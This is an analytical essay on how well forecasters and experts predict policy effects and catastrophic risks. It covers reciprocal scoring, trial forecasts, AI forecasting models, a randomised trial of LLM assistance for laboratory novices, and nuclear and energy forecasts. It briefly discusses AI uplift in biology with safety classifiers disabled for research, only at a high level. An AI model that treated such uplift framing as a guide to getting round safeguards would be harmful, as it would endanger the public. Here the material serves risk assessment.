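Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. Karger and colleagues divide forecasters into two teams that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. This works for questions that nobody can ever resolve, including what a policy would change. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and report honestly can best predict its median by estimating the true answer.

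Forecasters can also agree without doing honest work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If the other two give the same number, the third gains nothing by giving a different one. Careful work becomes the best strategy if everyone knows that at least one of the three will do it regardless, and believes that it always leads to the same number. Recruiting forecasters with good records makes the first assumption plausible, but the second is doubtful for catastrophic risks, where careful people disagree widely. In the nuclear survey, the median expert's estimate was five times the median superforecaster's.

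Forecasters also have reason to withhold information that the other team may lack, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams will find most things. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. For a more obscure source, with a 1% chance per person, the chance that all of them miss it is 61%. Anyone who does find it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

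Other forecasters might be lazy, or agree on answers with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions, keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

The researchers first tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and COVID-19 deaths in India. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and the control group entered a lottery that did not depend on their forecasts.

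The researchers scaled the errors so that the control group's average was zero and lower scores were better. The median score was −0.53 in the accuracy group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the control group. The superforecasters scored −0.87. When the researchers scored the whole range of values that people thought possible, the accuracy group did slightly better than the reciprocal group, scoring −0.61 compared with −0.51.

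Participants in the reciprocal group seem to have given their own best estimates, as the theory predicts. For daily COVID-19 deaths in India, their median was 2,464, close to the accuracy group's 2,406 and far from the superforecasters' 1,565. So the reward encouraged people to be accurate, but it didn't enable them to predict what better forecasters would say. Because the experiment used short-term questions for which participants could look up past data, it doesn't show that the method works for rare events or the effects of policies.

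### Ranking 13 COVID-19 policies

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues tried the method on policies. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters from earlier tournaments, including FOCUS, spent two weeks estimating American COVID-19 deaths as things stood and under each of 11 policies and two bundles. The first column of figures shows the reductions the paper reports. The second shows the median baseline of 285,000 deaths in the paper's appendix minus the median forecast for each policy.

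| Policy | Reported reduction in 2020 deaths | Difference between the medians |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term bundle: mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks | 48,000 | 48,800 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 27,500 | 35,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 22,250 | 23,900 |
| Federal mask mandate | 20,750 | 30,000 |
| Long-term bundle: closed schools, vaccine prize and contact tracing | 20,000 | 30,000 |
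| Free masks for everyone | 16,500 | 25,000 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 | 18,200 |
| $100 billion for testing | 13,500 | 20,000 |
| Closing indoor dining | 10,250 | 18,700 |
| Closing universities | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Federal contact tracing | 8,500 | 18,300 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 | 7,500 | 12,000 |
| $20 billion vaccine prize | 0 | 15,000 |

The teams' rankings for 2020 largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). The short-term bundle and the stay-at-home order rank highest in both columns, but some of the other rankings depend on the calculation. The estimate for the vaccine prize is either zero or 15,000 lives saved, and the ban on gatherings of more than 10 falls from third place to sixth.

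Karger and colleagues later compared the ranking with other research. A study of 114 areas of Europe found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and that stricter mask rules probably did more than closing schools and universities. Two other analyses found only weak evidence that contact tracing reduced deaths. These findings fit the forecasts. However, several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the best single policy. Karger and colleagues suggest that the order they had described was stricter than most real American ones.

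This check is loose because the authors chose the comparisons after the fact, and the studies defined the policies differently and often measured infections instead of deaths. Some of the agreement may also be a coincidence. Karger and colleagues note that a federal ban on large gatherings might have little effect because local bans and public caution had already made such gatherings rare. But the European study estimated what restrictions on gatherings had achieved, so a policy could rank low in both cases for unrelated reasons.

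### Errors that both teams share

The forecasters' baselines could be checked against death counts, and they were much too low. The paper's main text gives the median forecast for 2020 as 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000. Many of those people had already died by August, so the error for the rest of the year was proportionally larger. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000 deaths, and the forecasters gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The count reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

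Agreement between the teams could not have revealed this. If T is the truth, b is an error that everyone shares, and e₁ and e₂ are the teams' separate errors, the difference between their answers is

(T + b + e₁) − (T + b + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The shared error disappears regardless of team size. Both teams drew on the same published models and news, so they could easily have made the same mistakes.

The estimates of policy effects may have been more accurate than the baselines. The short-term bundle was estimated to prevent 48,000 deaths, or 17% of the appendix baseline. If that percentage was right, the bundle would have prevented about 64,000 of the actual deaths. But the teams could also have made the same error in estimating the percentage, which no death count would reveal.

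Reciprocal scoring can even discourage someone who notices the error from fully correcting it. In Karger and colleagues' model, forecasters care about both accuracy and the prize for matching others, so they report a weighted average of their own estimate and the one they expect from others. A forecaster in August 2020 might have correctly expected 379,000 deaths but known that everyone else would say 285,000. She would report 332,000 if she gave both goals equal weight, and about 294,000 if the prize mattered nine times as much to her as accuracy.

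Some forecasters did behave like this. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, by 15% on average. Seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate. Four had thought the other team might be biased.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another group's forecasts, to judge how much different measures would reduce such risks. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used the method for its long-run questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at about 2%, and the median AI specialist put it at 12%. A forecaster paid to match one of these groups should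 therefore answer 2% or 12%, depending on the group. The organisers have to choose which group to reward people for matching, and they can't use the scores to determine which group is right.

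## How well experts predict randomised trials

A randomised trial can often show which of two groups of forecasters is right about an effect, which reciprocal scores can't do. Random assignment prevents confounding, so the untreated group shows roughly what would have happened to the treated group without the treatment. Forecasters can predict the outcomes with and without the treatment and the difference between them, and the trial gives a result to compare with each prediction.

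The result has an error of its own, however. If the true effect is τ, the forecast is f and the trial's standard error is s, the expected squared difference between the forecast and an unbiased trial's result is

(f − τ)² + s²

A perfect forecast can therefore look bad if the trial is small.

### How large the effects are

The largest set of such forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect predictions about their studies before the results are public. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyses all 100 projects that researchers posted there from 2020 to 2024. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, but the average forecast was "quite predictive" of the actual effect, so treatments with higher forecasts tended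 to have larger effects. Forecasts can be too high and still predictive because, for example, forecasts that are all double the actual effects rank the treatments correctly.

Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the field of the study didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

In some fields the exaggeration is severe. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) reanalysed forecasts of the effects of "nudges", which are small changes, such as a reminder or a reworded letter, that encourage people to do something.

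| What researchers tested | Average forecast | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 53 ways to encourage gym members to exercise | 2.5 extra visits a week | about 0.17 |
| 22 sets of text messages about flu vaccination | 4.5 more people vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 |
| 126 trials by two American nudge units | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 |

In all three cases, always predicting zero effect would have been more accurate than the behavioural scientists' forecasts. For the nudge units, the scientists' mean squared error was 54.6, compared with 7.5 for always predicting zero. Averaging the scientists' forecasts would have reduced their error, but not to 7.5. They were too high by 3.37 points on average, so the mean squared error of a group forecast would be at least 3.37², or 11.4. The same calculation shows that a group forecast would also have been less accurate than predicting zero in the gym and flu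 studies.

Always predicting zero is useless for choosing between treatments, though, because it ranks them all equally. These results show that the scientists were bad at judging the size of effects, but they provide little evidence about whether the scientists could pick the best nudge.

Bowen suggests that forecasters focus on the treatment and forget everything else that affects behaviour, such as work schedules and the weather. Past evidence may also mislead them. *How Do Policymakers Update* points out that pilot programmes run by charities often have larger but less certain effects than the programmes that follow, so people who ignore the uncertainty will expect too much. Either mechanism could inflate estimates of what safety measures achieve. But the exaggeration in Bowen's three cases ranges from about twofold to fifteenfold, so no single correction would have fixed them all.

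### Choosing the better of two policies

People seem to be better at ranking, at least in groups. *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, by Otis, analyses over 9,000 forecasts that 863 experts, mainly economists, made about seven large trials. The trials tested policies such as cash transfers and psychotherapy in Kenya, wage subsidies in Jordan and vaccination incentives in Sweden. For 161 pairs of policies, Otis counted how often forecasters gave the higher forecast to the policy that worked better. Individual experts were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average forecasts of random groups of 30 experts were right 86% of the time, and 92% of the time for pairs in which the trial had found a reasonably clear difference.

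In the Swedish trial, a payment of about $24 raised COVID-19 vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, and information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7. Only 55% of individual experts expected the payment to work better, but the average forecast of ten experts got this right 95% of the time. If the experts' forecasts had followed a bell curve, averages of ten would have been right only about 65% of the time. Perhaps the experts who favoured the payment expected a big difference, while the rest expected none or a small one in the other direction, so the average usually favoured the payment.

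Larger groups do better only if the average expert is right, and are wrong more reliably if the average expert is wrong. The 161 pairs overlap because a trial of several policies compares each with all the others, so they provide less evidence than 161 separate tests would. Otis says he made no adjustment for this.

In DellaVigna and Pope's study of incentives, group averages also ranked treatments much better than individuals did. The rank correlation between forecasts and results was about 0.4 for the typical individual, 0.83 for the academics' average forecast and 0.95 for the online workers' average forecast. The online workers were much worse than the academics, however, at judging the overall level of effort. If ranking catastrophic risks is similar to ranking incentives for a key-pressing task, a safety funder who only needs a ranking might do as well with a large group of attentive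 amateurs as with specialists.

Even ranking interventions takes more than one skill, because recognising those that work is different from recognising those that fail. In *Academics are more specific, and practitioners more sensitive, in forecasting interventions*, Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) compared 14,076 forecasts by 1,181 people with the results of an experiment on 32,059 participants. The experiment tested 75 hypothesised effects of interventions meant to reduce hostility between Americans of different parties, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Academics and practitioners who work directly on these problems both forecast more accurately than members of the public. Academics correctly identified more of the interventions that failed, while practitioners correctly identified more of those that worked.

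Temperament may explain part of that difference. Someone who predicts that every intervention will work will identify all the successes and none of the failures. But general optimism or pessimism can't easily explain why practitioners were also better at predicting which interventions would do best, and academics at predicting which would do worst. A funder trying to eliminate weak proposals might therefore want different advisers from one looking for a single outstanding project.

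### Experts who did not revise

Forecasters could make up for a bad first guess by learning from early results. Researchers tested this by asking 280 academics and policy researchers in the United States and Pakistan to forecast the results of a trial. In the trial, Pakistani provincial politicians recorded phone messages for their constituents, and some of the messages asked a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The trial measured whether the calls changed what voters thought of the politicians and the government. They didn't, and neither had the calls in an earlier pilot with 1,200 households.

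The experts' average forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects, and the experts remained too optimistic even after learning that the pilot had found nothing. The researchers also randomly varied whether experts saw the pilot's results before or after forecasting how many people would answer the politician's question. Seeing the results first lowered forecasts by about 16 percentage points among experts who said they were unfamiliar with this kind of research, but made almost no difference among those who said they were familiar with it.

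The unfamiliar experts lowered their forecasts after a failed pilot, even though they could reasonably have thought that researchers who went ahead with a full trial might have fixed whatever went wrong. The self-described specialists may have ignored the failure because they had stronger prior beliefs, but those beliefs were not accurate enough to justify ignoring it.

### AI models as forecasters of trials

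AI models may already be better than people at forecasting the size of effects. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the registered plans of economics studies, nearly all randomised, whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. For the 21 most recent papers, the mean squared error of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero. These errors are in squared standard deviations of the outcome, so that outcomes such as incomes and test scores can be compared. After subtracting the trials' own sampling error, where it was known, the figures were 0.015 and 0.038.

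The model had about half the error of a forecaster who always predicts zero, whereas the behavioural scientists who predicted the nudge trials had seven times as much. These results aren't directly comparable, because the trials were different and no human experts answered Vivalt's questions.

The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. Each forecast included a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models it did so 75% to 83% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so a funder could use the width of the range to decide which forecasts to trust. That is hard to do with human forecasts when higher confidence goes with lower accuracy.

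Vivalt's sample over-represents studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plan was longer. A one-sentence description, such as the "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" in the AI risk survey, would give a model or a person much less information.

### The trial of AI help in the laboratory

The closest test of forecasts about AI and catastrophic risk is a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, with almost no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The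 other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off.

The main outcome was whether a participant grew human cells, assembled DNA and produced a relatively safe virus, three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%).

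Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. These are the published medians, with the gaps and ratios calculated from them.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
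| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists know the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from both success rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The differences between the groups are uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but the same order appeared in more than three-quarters of the institute's random resamples of the answers.

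The groups rank differently if we compare their predictions of AI's effect instead of the two success rates. The virologists' implied ratio of 1.3 was closer to the result than the superforecasters' 2.0, and their predicted gap between the two rates was only 2 percentage points further off. The virologists mainly misjudged the baseline success rate. Scoring only the two success rates would have made it seem that superforecasters understood the effect of AI much better, when most of their advantage came from knowing how often beginners fail.

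The trial was also too small to refute every forecast. Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.3 implied by the overall medians. The counts imply an interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points for the gap, which excludes the 15 points implied by the overall medians but only just excludes the superforecasters' 8 points. The data are therefore much stronger evidence against the forecast absolute effect than against the forecast relative effect.

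AI may have helped somewhat. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without AI. The figures were 18% and 12% for producing the virus, and 16% and 18% for assembling DNA. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If this estimate is right, the forecasters predicted the correct direction but overestimated the size of the effect, as in the social science trials.

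Overoptimism about the baseline also left the trial unable to measure the effect precisely. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would be enough to detect that difference. But the actual success rate without AI was 6.6%, and by the same method, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 350 people per group.

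Experts have overestimated AI's help elsewhere. According to InfoQ (2025), a technology news site, experts predicted that AI tools would make experienced programmers about 40% faster in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The programmers took 19% longer with them. The data are from February to June 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025 but considers its results unreliable, mainly because many developers now refuse to take part if it means working without AI. Those who still take part may be the ones who benefit least from it. A randomised trial gives a reliable comparison only if people will accept being assigned to either condition, and for some uses of AI they may no longer do so.

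### What the surprise did to forecasts of outbreaks

The forecasters had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the Forecasting Research Institute's count, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, although the institute wrote in its summary that most forecasters revised slightly downwards.

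That may be reasonable, because the trial tested models from 2025 and the question was about 2028. The outbreak could also start with a laboratory accident or a skilled attacker, neither of which depends much on whether novices succeed.

The forecasters' answers about a future trial fit this explanation. If a repeat in 2026 found that 5% of people succeeded without AI and 25% with it, a fivefold gain, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Suppose that 0.2% of the original risk has nothing to do with novices using AI, and the other 0.1% is proportional to their success rate. Multiplying the second part by five gives

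0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%

which matches the forecast. For a trial in which 50% succeed, the same rule gives 1.2%, and the median forecaster said 1.3%. On this reading, the forecasters thought that AI help for novices accounted for about a third of the risk at a 5% success rate. Preventing that help altogether could then remove no more than about 0.1 percentage points, unless novices became much more successful.

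But these answers are hard to reconcile with the first survey. Before the results came out, the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, and the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. When asked to assume 25% success in a later trial, forecasters gave a median risk of 0.7%, more than twice as high despite the slightly lower success rate. The medians may come from different people, as in the nuclear survey, and forecasters may have changed their minds about how much the trial matters. Or they may have raised their answers because they thought a dramatic result should change their estimate a lot. Comparing each person's answers would help distinguish these explanations.

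### From trials to catastrophes

People who forecast a trial accurately can still disagree widely about the risk it was meant to inform. The Forecasting Research Institute picked out the 15 people, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, who had predicted the laboratory results most accurately. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.18%, not far below the whole sample's 0.3%, but the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference. If skill at forecasting trials carried over to catastrophic risk, we might expect them to agree more closely.

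This is less surprising given how much the trial left out. Hong and colleagues supplied the equipment and materials, let participants do the tasks separately and simplified some of them. They warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst that AI could enable. To cause an epidemic, someone who succeeded in that laboratory would still have to obtain materials, work undetected and make something that spreads, and no trial will measure the whole sequence.

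Most trials that experts have forecast also have common outcomes that arrive within weeks or months, so forecasters can learn from similar studies and correct themselves. DellaVigna and Vivalt can even shrink exaggerated forecasts, because they have dozens of results to calculate the correction from. Nobody has a comparable record for measures against catastrophe. The treatments in trials are specific, too, such as a payment of $24 or access to named models. Otis's experts compared policies within one trial, on one outcome, so we can't infer from their 86% whether experts could rank a treaty against a software filter when the two address different dangers.

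Active Site's trial is also limited as evidence about safety work, because it measured what AI adds to people's abilities and not what a safeguard takes away. Forecasters who overestimate the first can overestimate the second as a result. Suppose they think AI raises a yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.6%, and that a safeguard would block three-quarters of the increase. They will estimate that the safeguard reduces the risk by 0.3 percentage points. If AI raises the risk only to 0.3%, the safeguard reduces it by 0.075 points, even though they were right about the share of the increase it blocks.

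Forecasters might also overestimate how well a safeguard works, as they did with nudges. The laboratory trial can't test for that, but it could if researchers added a third group. One group would have the internet alone, another would have models with their protections off, and the third would have the same models with their protections on. Before the trial began, experts would predict all three success rates, which would imply a prediction of how much of AI's help the protections remove. Researchers would need a task at which AI clearly helps, since otherwise the protections would have no help to remove. In mid-2025, growing cells was the only one of the three core tasks at which AI came close to clearly helping.

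## Past estimates compared with later outcomes

Nobody can run a trial on the spread of nuclear weapons or the pace of AI research, but people have made forecasts about such things for decades, and some of the dates they forecast for have now passed. Open Philanthropy points out that many old forecasts can't be scored, because they are too vague or the information needed to check them isn't available. Usable records exist for AI progress, world politics, energy costs and reactor accidents.

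### AI progress since 2022

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 172 questions, and 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 169 participants on those 38. Four of the 38 were about how well AI would do on particular tests. This table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

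| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Progress in language models raised all four scores, so the outcomes were closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. Based on the superforecasters' figures, the chance of all four occurring would have been about 3 in 100,000 if they were independent. If they were as closely linked as possible, it would have been 2.3%, the lowest of the four figures.

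The experts were less surprised by these four results, and AI specialists had also given a much higher risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. But across the 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and accuracy was almost uncorrelated with participants' views on any of the long-run risks. Knowing who had forecast well up to 2025 therefore didn't help to choose between high and low estimates of risk.

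A modest relationship between skill and beliefs about risk could still exist. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 or more to be statistically significant. Luck also has a large effect on scores from 38 questions. If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would shrink to 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which could easily have fallen short of significance in the tournament.

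Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such rules do well on these. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Someone estimating a reduction in risk could use a trend as the baseline, but people would still have to judge what a new safeguard would change, and none of the 38 results tests how well they do that.

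### When a capability arrives early

In their survey of biosecurity experts, Williams and colleagues asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most respondents expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A mistake like this changes the value of a safeguard even if the experts understand the safeguard perfectly. Suppose the risk is R₀ without some AI capability and R₁ with it, the chance that the capability arrives in time is q, and a safeguard removes a share s of the risk that the capability adds. The expected reduction is

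q × s × (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose an expert shares the survey's median forecasts, which put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passes the virology test. She also gives AI a 10% chance of passing in time. Her 0.3% averages over both possibilities, so R₀, the risk if AI does not pass, is about 0.17%. If a safeguard would block half of the risk added when AI passes, her expected reduction is 0.07 percentage points, or 22% of her baseline. Once AI passes the test, the same safeguard removes 0.67 points, or 44% of the new baseline. The absolute reduction is then ten times her estimate, and the relative reduction is twice her estimate.

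Conditional questions make this mistake easy to correct. Williams and colleagues asked for the risk given specific capabilities, so a reader can change an expert's forecast for a capability from 10% to 100% and keep her other answers. The 21.5% that AI experts gave for dangerous capabilities can't be updated this way, because it combines each expert's unstated forecast of AI progress with their other judgments.

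The repair works only if people would revise their forecasts as they said they would once the condition was met. The forecasters in the study of Active Site's laboratory trial probably gave their first answers after AI had matched the virologists, yet their median risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, not close to 1.5%. They were a different panel answering a slightly different question. Still, it looks as though people either revise less than their conditional forecasts imply or find a test result less alarming than they expected once it arrives.

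### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The longest record comes from a side project to Philip Tetlock's research on political experts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also forecast whether 40 borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

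Specialists in nuclear proliferation did better than the other participants on the weapons questions, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They were better at telling likely nuclear powers from unlikely ones, and they did this without giving every country a high probability. When specialists put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Specialists also clearly beat a rule that always predicted no change over 10 and 25 years. Expertise gave no advantage on questions about borders, where specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092.

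*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a reply to the study, suggests that proliferation is so technical that a well-informed outsider will almost certainly miss something important. If so, specialists might also be better than outsiders at judging a technical safeguard such as DNA screening, but perhaps not at judging whether rival states will honour a treaty.

However, the evidence is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers over the whole period, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on three countries. The study had only four proliferation specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 points and were told to round very small chances down, and 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues add that they deliberately picked questions on which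 forecasters had a chance of doing well.

The 34 participants in 1997 were also asked how likely someone was to use a nuclear weapon in combat. The yearly rates in this table are the constant rates that would produce the average forecasts.

| Period | Proliferation specialists | Others | Specialists' yearly rate | Others' yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
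| 50 years | 29% | 30% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists have the better score so far. But the specialists had put the probability of that outcome at 89% on average and the others at 82%, so it is only weak evidence that the specialists forecast better. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73 (lower is better).

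The last column shows a different problem. At the yearly rate implied by the non-specialists' ten-year forecast, the risk over a century would be 75%, but they said 42%. They probably settled on a number for the first period and didn't raise it enough for the longer ones, though they may instead have expected the world to become safer. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that many answers to the other questions were also raised too little for longer periods. Based on these forecasts, a measure that halves the risk would lower it by 6.5 percentage points over ten years but only 21 over a hundred, so a survey's choice of period could make the measure look more or less urgent.

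The study can't show whether anyone knew how to prevent proliferation, because participants forecast only what would happen, not how particular policies would change it. They overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons. They may have exaggerated those countries' ambitions, or they may have judged the ambitions correctly but underestimated how well sanctions, inspections and alliances would restrain them. Both mistakes would produce the same scores, but the second would mean that participants had undervalued safety work.

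### What research money buys

Energy researchers have asked experts a question much closer to the one about safety measures. Between 2009 and 2011, three teams asked 114 experts what five technologies would cost in 2030 if governments spent a low, medium or high amount on research. Anadon, Baker and colleagues (2014), in *Too early to pick winners*, combined the answers. If C₁ is the forecast cost with low funding and C₂ the forecast cost with medium funding, they define the return on the extra money as

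(C₁ − C₂) / C₁

which is a relative reduction with cost in place of risk.

The median return was about 20% for nuclear power, solar power, biofuels and electricity from biomass, and 40% for capturing carbon dioxide at power stations. Depending on the study, going from a low to a medium budget could mean spending 1.5 times as much or about 16 times as much. As in the surveys on catastrophe, where very different packages were each estimated to remove about half of the risk, respondents may have started with a rough idea of what a decent programme achieves and adjusted it too little for the programme's size. They did expect each extra dollar to buy less as budgets grew.

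The teams' experts also disagreed about where money would help most. Each of the five technologies ranked first or second for at least one team, and only carbon capture did so for two. Biofuels ranked near the top for the European team and near the bottom for the two American ones. Anadon and colleagues suggest this was because the United States was already investing heavily in biofuels, which would make more funding look less useful. In that case the European and American experts may have agreed about biofuel research and differed only in their baseline levels of funding.

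Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini (2013), in *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, used answers from 67 experts to fit an equation in which each doubling of public research funding lowers the expected cost of building a nuclear reactor by the same percentage. They estimated that percentage at 8%, so in their equation a tenfold increase in funding would lower the cost by about 24%.

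Expected costs differed more between groups of experts than they did when the budget doubled. Experts from industry expected costs 32% higher than academics did, and Americans expected costs 22% lower than Europeans did. These differences don't make the 8% estimate for doubling the budget wrong, because most of the experts gave answers for several budgets and a pessimist could be pessimistic about all of them. But a funder who compared one group's forecast for a small budget with another group's forecast for a large one would mostly be measuring the difference between the groups.

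In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng and colleagues (2021) checked experts' forecasts of the costs of six energy technologies, made at various dates, against actual costs in 2019. They also made forecasts with two simple kinds of model, using data available at the time. One kind assumes that costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and the other assumes that they fall by a fixed percentage each year. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

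*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies. Both sets of forecasts were too high for five of the six. The researchers caution that six technologies over at most ten years are not enough to establish that models are better in general, especially since the costs of energy technologies tend to rise and fall together.

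Experts are sometimes too optimistic about technology as well. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Making every forecast more optimistic to correct for experts' past pessimism about wind and solar power would have made these two forecasts less accurate.

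None of these comparisons tests the effect of research funding. Suppose an expert had forecast that a technology would cost $100 with low funding and $80 with medium funding, governments chose low funding, and the cost turned out to be $60. The low-funding forecast was much too high, but medium funding might still have cut the cost by 20%, which would now be $12 rather than $20. It might also have made no difference, if something other than research was lowering the cost. Meng and colleagues think that policy and market forces across the whole energy sector probably explain why costs fell faster than forecast. A cost below both forecasts is therefore not evidence that research funding reduces costs more than experts thought.

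Governments change research budgets, so someone could check whether costs fell furthest where funding rose most. The result would be hard to interpret because governments tend to fund technologies that already look promising.

A newer approach is to ask experts for something they can judge more easily. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate how complex a technology's components are and how much they need customising for each site, then used past data to convert those ratings into rates of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. Safety experts could rate safeguards similarly, for example by how easily an attacker could get around them, but nobody has the past data needed to convert such ratings into estimates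 of catastrophes prevented.

### Reactor accidents, calculated and counted

To calculate the chance of damage to a reactor's core, nuclear engineers trace how equipment failures and human errors could combine. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared typical results for light-water reactors, the most common kind, with the history of nuclear power, which then amounted to 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year). Cores had been damaged at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, which makes three cases if Fukushima's three damaged reactors are counted once, or five if they are counted separately.

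The last column of this table shows the probability of at least as many accidents as the lower of the two observed counts, if the calculated rate were correct and accidents were independent.

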